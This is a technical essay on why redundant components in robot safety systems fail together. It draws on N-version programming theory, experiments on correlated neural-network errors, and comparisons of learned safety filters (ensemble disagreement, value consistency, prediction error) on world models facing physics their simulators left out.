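In the 1970s and 1980s, engineers proposed making critical programs safer by having several teams write the same program separately and taking a majority vote of the outputs, a scheme known as N-version programming. They hoped the programs would fail independently. If so, two programs that each fail on one input in a thousand would fail together on one in a million.

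Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out when that multiplication is correct. For each input $x$, let $\theta(x)$ be the proportion of programmers, out of everyone who might have written the program, whose version would fail on $x$. Inputs arrive with certain frequencies, and $E$ stands for the average over them. One randomly chosen version fails with probability $E[\theta]$. Two versions from separate teams fail together on a *given* input with probability $\theta(x)^2$, since neither team influenced the other. But nobody knows in advance which input will come, so the average has to run over all of them:

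$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta^2] = E[\theta]^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

The first term is the combined failure rate the engineers had hoped for. The second is the variance of $\theta$, which measures how much difficulty differs from one input to another. It can't be negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise, the programs fail together at a higher rate than the first term, even if the teams that wrote them never met.

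In an example from Eckhardt and Lee, two coins each show tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. The conditions are equally likely, and the same one always holds for both coins. Each coin therefore shows tails half the time. Both show tails with probability $0.5 \times 0.4^2 + 0.5 \times 0.6^2 = 0.26$, compared with 0.25 for independent coins, because tails on one coin makes the second condition more likely, which makes tails on the other coin more likely too.

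The gap is much larger when failures are rarer and more uneven. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, work through an example with five possible inputs, one of which makes up 99% of the traffic and never causes a failure. On the four rare inputs, the share of versions that fail ranges from 10% to 70%. A single version fails with probability 0.0058. Multiplying the failure probabilities of two versions would give about 0.00003 for both failing, but the true figure is 0.0037, some 110 times higher. Once one version has failed, the chance that the other fails on the same input rises from 0.6% to 64%, because the first failure shows that the input is almost certainly one of the hard ones.

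For a robot, a component built from a simulator takes the place of the program version, and a physical condition takes the place of the input. A physical condition $x$ is a combination of floor, load, temperature, wear and so on, and $\theta(x)$ is the chance that a component built this way fails in it. For a component that learned on rigid ground, $\theta$ is nearly zero on concrete but may be large on foam. A simulator with missing physics is therefore likely to give $\theta$ a high variance.

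Eckhardt and Lee had separate teams in mind, and components from one simulator have more in common than that. The same algebra covers this case if one applies it a second time. Let $\theta_s(x)$ be the chance that a component built from simulator $s$ fails in condition $x$, and imagine the team picking $s$ at random from the simulators it might have used. Two components from two separately picked simulators fail together in condition $x$ with probability $(E_s[\theta_s(x)])^2$. Two components from one simulator do so with probability

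$$E_s[\theta_s(x)^2] = (E_s[\theta_s(x)])^2 + \mathrm{Var}_s(\theta_s(x))$$

Building two components from the same simulator therefore raises the probability that they fail together in that condition by the variance in failure rate between simulators. Suppose that half the available simulators represent soft floors, and components built from them never fail on foam, while components built from the others fail there 80% of the time. Two components from one simulator fail together on foam with probability 0.32, and two from separately picked simulators with probability 0.16. But if every available simulator treats floors as rigid, the variance is zero, and the probability is 0.64 whether the team uses one simulator or two.

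The analogy is imperfect in several ways. Software versions all compute the same answer, whereas the policy, detector and fallback do different jobs, and a condition that makes walking hard may be easy to detect. The squared term is also valid only if the versions fail independently for a given input. The robot's components don't, because the fallback starts from the posture the policy left, and a worse stumble makes recovery harder even on the same floor. This raises the joint failure rate. Finally, Eckhardt and Lee treated inputs as independent draws from a fixed distribution. A robot that works on foam on Monday is probably there on Tuesday too, so its failures will cluster, and moving it to another site changes the distribution.

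### Different methods, and a single number for sharing

The variance appears because both versions find the same inputs hard. Littlewood and Miller, in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989), asked what changes when the teams have to use different methods, such as different programming languages or test procedures. Each method then has its own difficulty function, and for one version by method A and one by method B

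$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B] + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B)$$

The covariance is positive when inputs that are hard for A tend to be hard for B, and negative when they tend to be easy for B. If it is negative, two versions fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

This version of the theory suits a robot better, because the backups can have a difficulty function of their own. Let $\theta_P(x)$ be the policy's chance of failing in condition $x$ and $b(x)$ the chance that the two backups between them let such a failure through. Then

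$$h = E[\theta_P\, b] = f\,\bar b + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_P, b)$$

where $\bar b$ is the average of $b(x)$ over all the conditions the robot meets, whether or not they trouble the policy. Go back to the invented example and suppose that the robot meets the missing effect in 1% of its runs, and that the policy fails in 90% of those. The backups look good on average, since they work well in the other 99% of runs, and $\bar b$ comes to about 0.15. Multiplying by $f$ gives a harm of 0.0015. The covariance adds 0.0071, which is more than four fifths of the total. A team that tests its backups on a representative spread of conditions and multiplies will miss nearly all of the danger.

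Littlewood and colleagues doubt that a team can get the covariance below zero. They know of two data sets from which Littlewood and Miller had calculated it, one giving a positive value and the other a negative one. The negative value came from an experiment with deliberately planted errors, which they call rather contrived. No ordinary project has the dozens of versions needed to establish the sign. They still expect two different methods to do better than one method used twice, if the methods are equally good, because two difficulty functions will hardly ever match exactly. For robots, one candidate for a negative covariance is a detector that reacts to the simulator's own errors, which should work best in the conditions where the policy is most likely to fail.

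The condition that the methods are equally good matters because, as Littlewood and colleagues point out, a second method can fail on different inputs and still be so much less reliable that the mixed pair is worse than two versions by the better method. A robot team can run into this quickly. Suppose that the independent fallback in the invented example, which learned from a few hours of hardware data, has $r = 0.2$ when physics is missing and $r = 0.3$ for ordinary failures, where the fallback from the simulator has $r = 0.1$. Switching to the independent fallback then reduces harm only if missing physics causes more than about two thirds of the policy's failures.

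Engineers who work with pumps, valves and sensors often use something simpler, the *beta-factor model*. Two identical components each fail with probability $p$, and a fraction $\beta$ of those failures comes from a shared cause that takes out both. The chance of losing both is then about

$$\beta p + \big((1-\beta)\,p\big)^2$$

With $p = 0.01$ and $\beta = 0.1$, this comes to 0.0011, against 0.0001 for independent components. Nearly all of it comes from the first term, so if $\beta$ stays the same, cutting each component's failure rate tenfold cuts the combined rate only about tenfold, rather than the hundredfold expected for independent components.

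The model's weakness is that $\beta$ is hard to estimate for the robot. Engineers can estimate it for pumps from records of past failures, but no comparable record exists for a policy, a detector and a fallback from one simulator, and a value carried over from hardware could be badly wrong. In the invented example, shared causes turn about 85% of the policy's failures into joint failures, so using $\beta = 0.1$ would underestimate the harm by a factor of about eight. Eckhardt and Lee had already objected to single-number models because the chance of failing together varies with the input. For the robot, $\beta$ is small on concrete and close to 1 on whatever the simulator left out. The model is still useful for a first estimate, provided that the team tries values near 1 as well as the usual small ones.

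### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss the work with each other. The task, which came from an aerospace company, was to read simulated radar echoes and decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. Before acceptance, each program had to pass its own set of 200 random test cases, because a shared set could have filtered out common mistakes. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared 241 results per case with those of a reference program.

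Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9% of cases. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same case about 126 times, a number that follows from the test statistic Knight and Leveson report. This happened 1,255 times. On two of the cases, eight programs failed. Programs from different universities also failed on the same cases, so a common teacher does not explain the shared failures.

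In their account of the mistakes, four programmers compared the cosines of angles where they should have compared the angles. The two comparisons are mathematically equivalent, but they can give different results when precision is limited. Each of the four programs failed between 71 and 206 times because of this mistake, but it made more than one program fail on the same case only eight times. Other programmers forgot one of the two ways in which three points can lie on a straight line. One of their programs failed 231 times and another 37 times, and all 37 of those cases were among the 231. How much the failures overlapped depended on the code around the shared mistake. Similarly, a shared row in a trace shows where joint failure is possible, but the size of the problem is unknown until somebody tests it.

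The result caused a long argument. Knight and Leveson had foreseen the obvious objections. The programmers were students, but many had worked professionally, and the one with the most real-time experience wrote a program that shared several faults with others. The programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, but Knight and Leveson thought that projects would probably write several versions of only their small, critical parts. They limited the finding to this one application and wrote that it did not mean that writing several versions never works.

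Littlewood and colleagues think that readers, especially in the United States, took in only half of Knight and Leveson's result. Knight and Leveson also used the same data to calculate how groups of three programs would do under majority voting. On average, such a group was about ten times more reliable than a single program. Their failure counts imply that it would have been more than 600 times more reliable if the programs had failed independently. The independence assumption was therefore far too optimistic, but the redundancy was still worth having on average. Some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

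In *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) conclude from this experiment and from a software competition with thousands of entrants that adding a second, different program typically lowers the failure rate by one or two orders of magnitude. Those programs were written by separate people, so there is no reason to expect as much improvement from a detector and a fallback that came from the same simulator as the policy.

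### One good version, or one good simulator

A tenfold gain from a second program is worthwhile only if spending the same money elsewhere would not have achieved more. It may be better to write one program and spend the second team's budget on improving it.

Littlewood and colleagues don't think the evidence settles this. Testing has steeply diminishing returns because the faults that cause frequent failures turn up early, while each later fault takes longer to find and fixing it helps less. Past some point, a second version should therefore be the cheaper way to improve reliability. They cite an experiment in which a backup version masked about 70% of the main version's failures, in an application where the backup could be simpler than the program it protected. Keeping teams apart also has drawbacks. Airbus used diverse software in its A320 family, but Boeing decided against it for the 777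 because it judged that separation would restrict conversations between software and system engineers. Those conversations are an important defence against requirements errors, which every version would share.

The robot's equivalent is to keep the one simulator and improve it, and the gain from doing so is the strongest quantitative argument for sharing. In the invented example, suppose the team finds and adds half of the missing physics, weighted by the failures it causes, and retrains the policy so that it no longer fails in those conditions. Failures from missing physics drop from 0.0090 to 0.0045 of runs. Even if the detector and the fallback are no better at handling the physics still missing, harm falls to 0.0044. That is lower than with an independent detector alone (0.0070) or an independent fallback alone (0.0077), and close to the rate with both replaced (0.0034). The gain is this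 large because improving the simulator lowers $f$, which multiplies everything else.

Hardware trials will reveal some effects but not all, and a better simulator doesn't change $m$ or $r$ for the failures that remain. If recent field failures have causes that the team could simulate, fixing the simulator probably comes first. If failures keep coming from new and unexpected causes, independent backups are the better choice.

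### Errors shared between neural networks

Knight and Leveson studied human-written programs. A robot's policy, detector and fallback are usually neural networks, so the question here is whether separately trained networks make different mistakes.

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, measured the correlation $\rho$ between the errors of small image classifiers. It is 0 if two networks' errors are independent and 1 if the networks are always wrong together. If each network fails with a small probability $p$, the chance that both fail is about $\rho p + p^2$, which is nearly the beta-factor formula with $\rho$ in place of $\beta$.

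Two networks with the same training data had error correlations of 0.71 to 0.74, on handwritten letters as well as on small photographs. Random starting weights made no visible difference, and neither did an extra layer in one of the networks. Training each network on its own half of the data helped most, but only brought the correlation down to between 0.57 and 0.66. Put 0.6 into the formula with $p = 0.01$, and the second network reduces the failure rate from 0.01 to about 0.006. Independence would have reduced it to 0.0001. (The networks in the experiment failed far more often than once in a hundred, and nobody should assume that the correlation stays put as networks improve.)

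Gottschalk and colleagues also tried penalizing the networks during training for making the same mistake. A strong penalty reduced the correlation to below 0.3, but it also reduced average accuracy from 91% to about 72%. A light penalty raised the accuracy of the pair by almost one percentage point. Giving the networks different views lowered the correlation without any penalty. When each of five networks saw a three-dimensional digit from its own angle, the average correlation was about 0.25. These networks were individually less accurate than the ones that read flat letters, at 70% to 82%, but the chance that at least one of the five was right reached 97%.

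Gottschalk and colleagues sorted the images by how uncertain the two networks were and found that errors were most correlated where the networks were most confident, which is a problem for any alarm that relies on a network's own uncertainty. The correlation was roughly 0.25 to 0.45 on the images where the networks were least certain and close to 1 where they were most confident. Confident mistakes are presumably rare, so the figures near 1 may rest on few cases. The direction still makes sense, because if both networks are confident and one is wrong, the other is nearly always wrong too. It also fits the failure of the disagreement alarm that Ahmed and Begum tried on their robot arm.

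In a more recent comparison covering a wider range of models, *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Sarna and Lin (2025) trained different kinds of model on the same data and compared their errors. In predicting house prices, every pair of models had positively correlated errors, and the correlation was above 0.7 among three of the methods, two that combine many decision trees and one that adds up smooth curves. On photographs, the errors of two convolutional networks were strongly correlated with each other but only weakly correlated with those of the other kinds of model. Correlations were more widespread among language models adapted to sort financial news than among the image models, which the researchers attributed to the language models' common architecture. They used small samples and did not tune the models for accuracy, so the pattern is more trustworthy than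 the exact values.

This differs from the finding of Gottschalk and colleagues that architecture hardly mattered, probably because they only added one layer to a network, whereas Li and colleagues switched to a different kind of algorithm. Li and colleagues also trained eight models of one type, leaving a different input variable out of each, and the models' errors were still moderately to strongly correlated. For a robot, this suggests that a detector gains very little independence from the policy by using a different network size or one fewer sensor reading. A detector that works on a different principle or from different measurements has a better chance of being independent. Neither experiment involved a simulator or a robot, though, so extending the results from image errors to robot falls is a guess.

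It is also hard to prove that a correlation is low. If a self-driving car used two independent networks, its developer could test each one separately to a much looser standard. Gottschalk and colleagues calculated that, in their most favourable case, this would cut the required test data by a factor of nearly 29,000. With a correlation of only 0.01, far lower than any they measured, the factor shrinks to about 100. Showing that the correlation is small enough to ignore takes about as much data as testing the complete system directly, which cancels the saving. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, had reached much the same conclusion about ordinary software, that at very low failure rates no feasible experiment can justify treating separately written versions as independent. Most robots have far looser targets than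 cars or aircraft. If a warehouse robot is allowed to drop a box once in a thousand runs, its developers can measure $h$ by direct testing and don't need to show that correlations are low.

Retraining can make a correct estimate out of date. Bloomfield and colleagues retrained a network that classifies computer-network sessions as harmless or attacks, and its accuracy rose from 97.7% to 99%. But it now misclassified 784 of the 170,603 test sessions that it had classified correctly before. They warn that if a network had been handling cases where another component is weak, retraining could make it fail on those cases too, creating a common failure while average accuracy improves. They did not test this. A robot team that updates its policy every month would have to measure $m$ and $r$ again each time, because the new policy fails in different places from the old one.

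## Which detectors notice physics the simulator left out

Whether a detector can catch a failure caused by missing physics depends mostly on what it compares. Every detector sets one quantity against another and raises an alarm when the gap passes a threshold. Missing physics can cause an alarm only if it moves one of the two quantities away from the other. Most designs make one of four comparisons:

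- *Inputs against simulated inputs.* The detector learns which sensor readings were common in the simulator and flags rare ones.
- *Networks against each other.* Several networks learn the same prediction task, and the detector flags states where their answers spread apart. This spread is called *ensemble disagreement*.
- *A safety value function against its own training target.* The detector scores the present state, waits one step, works out from the new state what the score should have been, and flags a shortfall.
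- *Predictions against measurements.* A model predicts the next sensor readings, and the detector flags a large *prediction error*, which is the difference between the prediction and what the sensors then measured.

A safety value function used alone, like the one in Agile But Safe, only compares a score with a fixed threshold and makes none of the comparisons above. In that system, both the score and the threshold came from the simulator.

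### The foam floor under each comparison

The inspection robot's simulator made every floor rigid. On the foam, the robot's joint angles, tilt and speeds are all ordinary at any one instant, so a detector that checks single instants against simulated inputs has little to flag. A detector that checks a short history has a better chance, because a foot on foam slows down over several readings, while a simulated foot stops almost at once. Randomization makes both detectors less sensitive, because every shove, bump and odd payload in training adds unusual readings to the set they treat as common.

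Ensemble disagreement has a more basic problem, because all the networks were trained on the same rigid floor. When the robot steps on foam with an ordinary posture and motor command, they all wrongly predict that the foot will stop at the surface. Disagreement measures how scarce the training data were near the current state and command, and both can be common in the training data even when the floor is foam. Disagreement rises only once a stumble has put the robot in postures that were rare in training, which may be too late.

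The comparison between a value function and its training target uses a real measurement, since the new state comes from the sensors. But the value function turns that measurement into a score before the comparison, and it learned its scores on the rigid floor. If the foam tilts the body two degrees further than expected, and the function rates both tilts as fully recoverable, the extra tilt creates no gap between the value and its target.

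Prediction error can rise at the first footfall. Its weakness is that it measures how wrong the model is and says nothing about danger.

### Safety filters built inside a world model

Researchers have compared three of these signals (disagreement, value consistency and prediction error) in systems that use a *world model*, a neural network that predicts the robot's next state or observation from the current one and an action. A world model is a simulator learned from recordings, so it lacks any physics the recordings did not contain.

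Camera images hold too many numbers to predict directly, so these world models work with a *latent state* $z$, a shorter list of numbers that summarises what the cameras show. At each step a dynamics network $f$ predicts the next latent state $\hat z_t$ from the previous one and the action. When the new image arrives, an encoder uses it to correct the prediction, which gives $z_t$. The model can also run without images, using only its own predictions, which researchers call *imagination*.

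Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, used imagination to build a detector and a fallback together. A classifier $l(z)$, which is negative in failure states, defines what counts as harm. Reinforcement learning inside the world model then approximates

$$V(z) = \min\left\{\, l(z),\ \max_a V\big(f(z,a)\big) \right\}$$

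Here a negative value means that the robot will fail whatever it does, which is the opposite of the sign convention in Agile But Safe. The fallback policy picks the action with the highest value. At run time the filter predicts where the task policy's next action would lead, and the fallback takes over if the value there is at or below a small threshold $\delta$. This method, called a *latent safety filter*, is a good place to look for common-mode failure because its detector and fallback both depend entirely on one learned simulator.

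Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, showed how a latent safety filter goes wrong. They trained a world model on data from a simulated car that never entered one of two forbidden regions. When they used the model to simulate driving into that region, the car's predicted position jumped to a safe spot elsewhere. A value function trained on such predictions will rate the region as safe.

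Their remedy, UNISafe, adds ensemble disagreement. Five or ten extra networks learn to predict the next latent state, each as a bell curve $\hat f_k$ with a centre and a width. The uncertainty is

$$u = H\!\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \hat f_k\right) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H(\hat f_k)$$

where $K$ is the number of networks and $H$ measures how spread out a distribution is. If all the curves coincide, the two terms are equal and $u$ is zero, however wide the curves are. This keeps ordinary noise from raising the signal. It also means that $u$ is zero when every network makes the same mistake.

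UNISafe treats any state with $u$ above a threshold as a failure while it learns the value function, so the fallback learns to steer away from unfamiliar situations as well as known hazards. Seo and colleagues set the threshold by *conformal prediction*, which here means measuring $u$ on held-out recordings and choosing a level that nearly all of them stay under. The resulting guarantee limits false alarms on familiar data, but not how many unfamiliar or wrongly predicted situations the detector misses.

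UNISafe works quite well in situations absent from the recordings. In a simulated block-plucking task with 1,000 starting positions, the task policy alone failed 41% of the time. The original filter reduced this to 30%, and UNISafe reduced it to 20%, with 8% of runs left unfinished. A cruder measure of disagreement, which does not separate noise from lack of data, reduced failures to 18% but left 28% of runs unfinished. On a real arm pulling blocks out of a Jenga tower, Seo and colleagues replayed 50 recorded runs that had ended in collapse, and fewer towers fell with UNISafe than with the original filter.

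Seo and colleagues also tried detectors that compare inputs with training inputs. In a version of the car task whose recordings never entered the failure region, a detector that judged only how common the latent state was recognised 56% of the unsafe states. A detector that judged the state and action together recognised 87%, and UNISafe's disagreement measure recognised 95%. They explain that a world model tends to map strange situations onto familiar latent states, so a detector that sees only those states lacks the evidence that the situation is strange.

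None of these tests changed the physics while the robot was working. Seo and colleagues assume that no unknown disturbance appears during operation, and warn that a prediction can be biased even in situations the detector classifies as familiar. A foam floor breaks that assumption and would probably cause this kind of bias.

The value-consistency detector is ACoFi, which Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026) describe in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*. It starts from a learned score $Q(z_t,a_t)$ for taking action $a_t$ in state $z_t$. One step later, the encoder has produced $z_{t+1}$ from a real image, and the filter computes the training target

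$$R_t = l(z_t) - \gamma \max\{\, 0,\ l(z_t) - V(z_{t+1}) \}$$

where $\gamma$, a number below 1, discounts the future. The signal is $\max\{Q(z_t,a_t) - R_t,\ 0\}$, the amount by which the score turned out too optimistic. After a run of optimistic scores the filter demands a higher score before it lets the task policy act.

In two simulated driving tasks, Huriot and colleagues found fewer safety violations with their method than with a fixed threshold, especially in conditions unlike the training data. So the signal responds to some unfamiliar conditions. However, they guarantee only that, over a long run, the share of steps on which the learned value after a task action falls below the margin stays near a limit the user sets. To extend this guarantee to actual safety, they assume that errors in the learned value correlate with changes in actual safety.

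### A car that travels faster than its model predicts

Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, tested that assumption and UNISafe's disagreement together, and proposed a filter that uses prediction error. Their filter repeats these steps:

1. The world model predicts the next latent state $\hat z_t$, the camera image arrives, and the encoder infers $z_t$.
2. The filter computes the prediction error $e_t = \lVert z_t - \hat z_t \rVert$.
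3. From the errors so far it sets a radius $q$. The method, *adaptive conformal inference*, enlarges the radius after errors that exceeded it and lets it shrink after errors that didn't, aiming for a chosen rate of exceedance.
4. It searches all latent states within that radius of the next prediction for the one with the lowest safety value. A cap on the radius, $q_{\max}$, keeps the search from wandering into states that make no physical sense.
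5. If the lowest value is at or below $\delta$, the fallback takes over.

When the model predicts well, the radius is small and the filter behaves like an ordinary latent safety filter. The filter starts each run with the radius at its maximum because it has no prediction errors to use yet.

In the first study, a simulated car had to avoid obstacles, and its world model learned from 1,500 recorded trajectories. Cao and Bansal then added a slippery zone that multiplied the car's speed by 1.5. The recordings included no such zone, so the car moved farther per step inside it than the model predicted.

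UNISafe's disagreement hardly changed when the car entered the zone, and it stayed below the alarm threshold until the car hit an obstacle. Cao and Bansal also mapped the disagreement over positions and headings and found no noticeable difference between the inside and outside of the zone. This is probably because the disagreement depends on the present state and action, and the car's positions, headings and steering commands in the zone were all familiar even though their consequences were new.

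ACoFi's signal stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered. The target $R_t$ was at least as high as the score $Q$, so the car's estimated safety was as high as expected or higher. The threshold did not adapt, and the car collided. The value function was trained in a world model with the wrong speed, and comparing it with a target computed partly from the value function itself could not reveal the mistake.

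The prediction error rose sharply on entry. The radius grew, the lowest value within it fell, and the fallback steered the car away in time.

This is the closest published experiment to the foam floor, but it only demonstrates individual runs and gives no failure counts. A team with a hand-written simulator could also have covered the zone by randomizing speed, so in that setting the zone would be a wrong parameter rather than missing physics. The failure of the other two signals is more worrying because the change was simple.

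### The robot arm, in simulation and on hardware

In the second study, a simulated Franka arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. The world model was trained on 3,000 scripted trajectories, 1,286 of them failures. The task policy was trained separately on 600 simulated trajectories.

Cao and Bansal first left the simulation unchanged, so the only errors were those any trained model makes. Their filter had the fewest failures and a success rate comparable to the others. They then created a mismatch, either by changing the model's time step from 0.1 seconds to 0.2 or 0.05, or by feeding the model images that were two or four steps old. Under these shifts their filter had the highest success rate and failed far less often than the original latent safety filter or ACoFi.

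UNISafe, though, had the lowest failure rate under the shifts, but it achieved this by leaving many tasks unfinished. Its disagreement kept crossing the threshold, so the fallback kept taking over and the arm eventually stalled. Cao and Bansal suggest that the networks disagree more often for the arm than for the car because the arm's images, actions and contacts are much more varied. So a detector based on disagreement can respond to a mismatch. Whether unfinished tasks are acceptable depends on the robot. An inspection robot that stops halfway across a mat loses some time, while a humanoid that stalls on a staircase may fall. The prediction-error filter also left more tasks unfinished under the shifts, because the task policy was not trained to resume after an interruption.

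In the hardware tests, a Franka arm used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin, and a run failed if the tomato ended up outside the bin. The world model learned from 500 trajectories that people recorded by remote control. Cao and Bansal replayed recorded commands instead of running a live task policy. They used 20 commands that normally ended in success and 20 that normally ended in failure, and tested each with four filters in three conditions, for 480 runs in total. A good filter prevents the failures without making the normally successful commands fail.

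| Condition | Original filter | ACoFi | UNISafe | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the training data | Many rescues | Many rescues | Many rescues | Many rescues |
| Forceful throw: the tomato suddenly jerked out of the pan | Very few | Very few | Many | Many |
| Images 10 steps old | Large drop | Large drop | Large drop | Many; the best rival had half as many |

The forceful throw is the best evidence in favour of disagreement. UNISafe detected it because the jerk was an unusual command, and its networks take the command as an input. With the old images, which were about two thirds of a second late at the arm's 15 steps per second, each image and each command was ordinary on its own, but together they were inconsistent. In the run that Cao and Bansal show in detail, the disagreement stayed under its threshold and ACoFi's signal stayed low, while the prediction error was high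 throughout.

Foam resembles the late images more than the forceful throw, because the posture and command are ordinary and only the result is strange. The study did not test soft surfaces or changed friction, so this is an argument from resemblance. Late images are also a measurement fault, which a detector that compares predictions with measurements is well placed to find.

There are other reasons to be cautious about the study. Each combination of filter and condition had only 20 replays of each type, and Cao and Bansal were testing their own method against competitors. Replayed commands do not react to what the fallback does, so UNISafe could not stall on hardware as it had in simulation. Cao and Bansal's filter also needed about 40 milliseconds per step, against 17 or 18 for the others. That fits within the arm's 67-millisecond step but might be too slow for a legged robot that acts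 every 20 milliseconds.

The method's guarantee is loose. At the hardware settings, with probability at least 75%, the error exceeds the radius on at most 45% of steps plus a start-up allowance of $17/T$ for a run of $T$ steps. For a ten-second run, the total is about 56% of steps. This bound assumes that the run resembles the calibration recordings, and Cao and Bansal note that the filter's own interventions can break that assumption. They do not claim guaranteed safety, so the case for the method depends on the experiments.

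### Agreement during long predictions

A detector can check one step ahead from fresh sensor readings, or run the model many steps ahead and look for trouble. Running many steps ahead gives earlier warning but introduces other problems.

In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied the type of latent model used in UNISafe and by Cao and Bansal. They trained it on four simulated control tasks, started imagined runs of 50 steps from familiar and unfamiliar states, and measured how much five networks disagreed during each run. Runs that began in unfamiliar states drifted towards regions that the training data covered well. There the networks agreed, although the imagined motion still differed from the true motion. For predictions one step ahead, disagreement reflected what the model had not learned, but over a long run it stopped tracking the accumulated error.

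If a robot's model predicts a stumble on foam, the predicted motion might therefore turn into an ordinary stride, with low disagreement from there on. If the robot performs well in the familiar region, the model also predicts too high a reward. Berger and colleagues saw this drift in plots of the runs and describe it as an observation, not a firm finding. For comparison, they ran an ensemble that predicts joint positions and speeds directly, without images. From an unfamiliar start, its predictions became unstable and its disagreement grew along with the error. A legged robot's detector could well be of this second type, in which case the drift may not arise.

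In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) examined the Robotic World Model, a published learned simulator for the four-legged ANYmal D. The simulator predicts 45 numbers describing the robot's body, joints and motor torques. A follow-up version has five output heads and uses the spread between their predictions as its measure of uncertainty. Singh compared this spread with the actual prediction error on recorded walking.

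The spread ranked the errors well. At 100 steps, or two seconds of walking, its rank correlation with the error was +0.90, where +1 would be a perfect ordering. Part of this correlation arises because both the error and the spread grow along any run. When Singh held the run and the depth fixed, the correlation was +0.42, still clearly positive.

The spread greatly underestimated the size of the prediction errors. If it were a correct standard deviation, about 68% of outcomes would fall within one spread of the prediction, but at 100 steps only 4.6% did. Covering 68% would require multiplying the spread by 6.6 at one step, by 31 at 100 steps and by 42 at 368 steps. An alarm threshold set from one-step checks will therefore be badly wrong for longer predictions.

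Singh traced the problem to several causes. The spread was already too small one step ahead. The five heads share 89% of their parameters, so they can disagree only about what the shared part of the network passes to them. The released code also feeds the average of the five predictions back to every head, which pulls their predictions together at each step. Letting each head continue from its own predictions raised the coverage at 100 steps from 4.6% to 33%.

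The model also has a separate estimate of random noise, which shrank almost to nothing in training for a purely mathematical reason. The training loss is the squared error of a random sample from the predicted bell curve, and its average is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\mu + \sigma\varepsilon - y)^2\big] = (\mu - y)^2 + \sigma^2$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the predicted centre and width, $y$ is the true value and $\varepsilon$ is standard random noise. Whatever the data, this is smallest when $\sigma$ is zero. A tiny noise estimate from this model therefore says nothing about the robot.

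Singh's attempts to build an alarm failed, though a good ranking might still make a good one. He tried to detect, during a run, when the prediction had become worse than assuming that nothing changes. A check on whether joint angles and speeds were consistent scored 0.54, where 0.5 is chance. He also used the spread, rescaled to the right size, to decide when to reset the model to the robot's true state, but resetting the same number of times on a fixed schedule gave lower errors.

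Singh also rebuilt the model from the 10,000 recorded time steps that its developers had released, in which the robot never falls. Policies trained inside three of these rebuilt models fell in at most 0.2% of 512 imagined episodes. In a conventional physics simulator, the same policies fell in all 80 episodes. Even when Singh gave the rebuilt models the true history, they predicted a real fall within the next 0.2 seconds in at most 12% of cases. A safety value function that learned from imagined failures in such a model would have almost no falls to learn from and would rate nearly every posture as recoverable.

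Singh, an independent researcher, carried out the audit alone, mostly on a 2017 laptop. It covers one robot trotting on flat ground, using recordings from a simulator and a physics model that Singh built by hand for the tests. No result comes from a real robot. The +0.90 and the 4.6% are for the released model, which may have been trained on the same recordings Singh used, while the finding about falls comes from models he rebuilt. The physics was the same throughout the uncertainty tests, so the good ranking shows that disagreement tracks error within familiar physics, but it is not evidence about a floor the model wasn't trained on.

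### Disagreement between randomized simulators

Disagreement can also come from a physics engine, without an ensemble of networks. A team that uses domain randomization already has many copies of the simulator with different friction, mass and motor strength. If the copies predict different outcomes for the same state and action, the outcome depends on parameters that the team doesn't know exactly.

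As, Qu and colleagues (2025) built on this idea in *SPiDR*. For a state $s$ and action $a$, they run $n$ randomized simulators one step forward and add up the variances of the predicted next state:

$$v(s,a) = \sum_{j} \mathrm{Var}(s_{1,j}, \ldots, s_{n,j})$$

where $s_{i,j}$ is the $j$-th number in the state that simulator $i$ predicts. During training, the policy pays a safety cost of $c(s,a) + \lambda\, v(s,a)$ in place of the plain cost $c(s,a)$, and the constant $\lambda$ sets how cautious it becomes. SPiDR uses the signal only in training, to keep the policy out of uncertain situations. It raises no alarm at run time, but the same quantity could drive one.

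Their guarantee states what disagreement between simulators can and cannot show. They bound the distance $D$ between any of the simulators and the real robot, with high probability, by

$$D \le C_1 v + C_2\,\varepsilon + r_n$$

The factors $C_1$ and $C_2$ don't depend on the disagreement $v$ and change only slowly with $n$. The remainder $r_n$ shrinks towards zero as the team adds simulators, but the term with $\varepsilon$ does not. Here $\varepsilon$ is the assumed limit on the distance between the real robot's behaviour and the average behaviour of the randomized simulators.

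On foam, $v$ stays small however many simulators there are, because the foot stops at the surface in all of them. The whole error is in $\varepsilon$, which cannot be measured with the simulators. The distance in the assumption is also a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which becomes infinite if something happens on the real robot that has zero probability in the simulators. The bound then gives no guarantee. Engineers choose the randomization with knowledge of the real system, which is how As and colleagues justify the assumption, and this is reasonable for wrong parameters.

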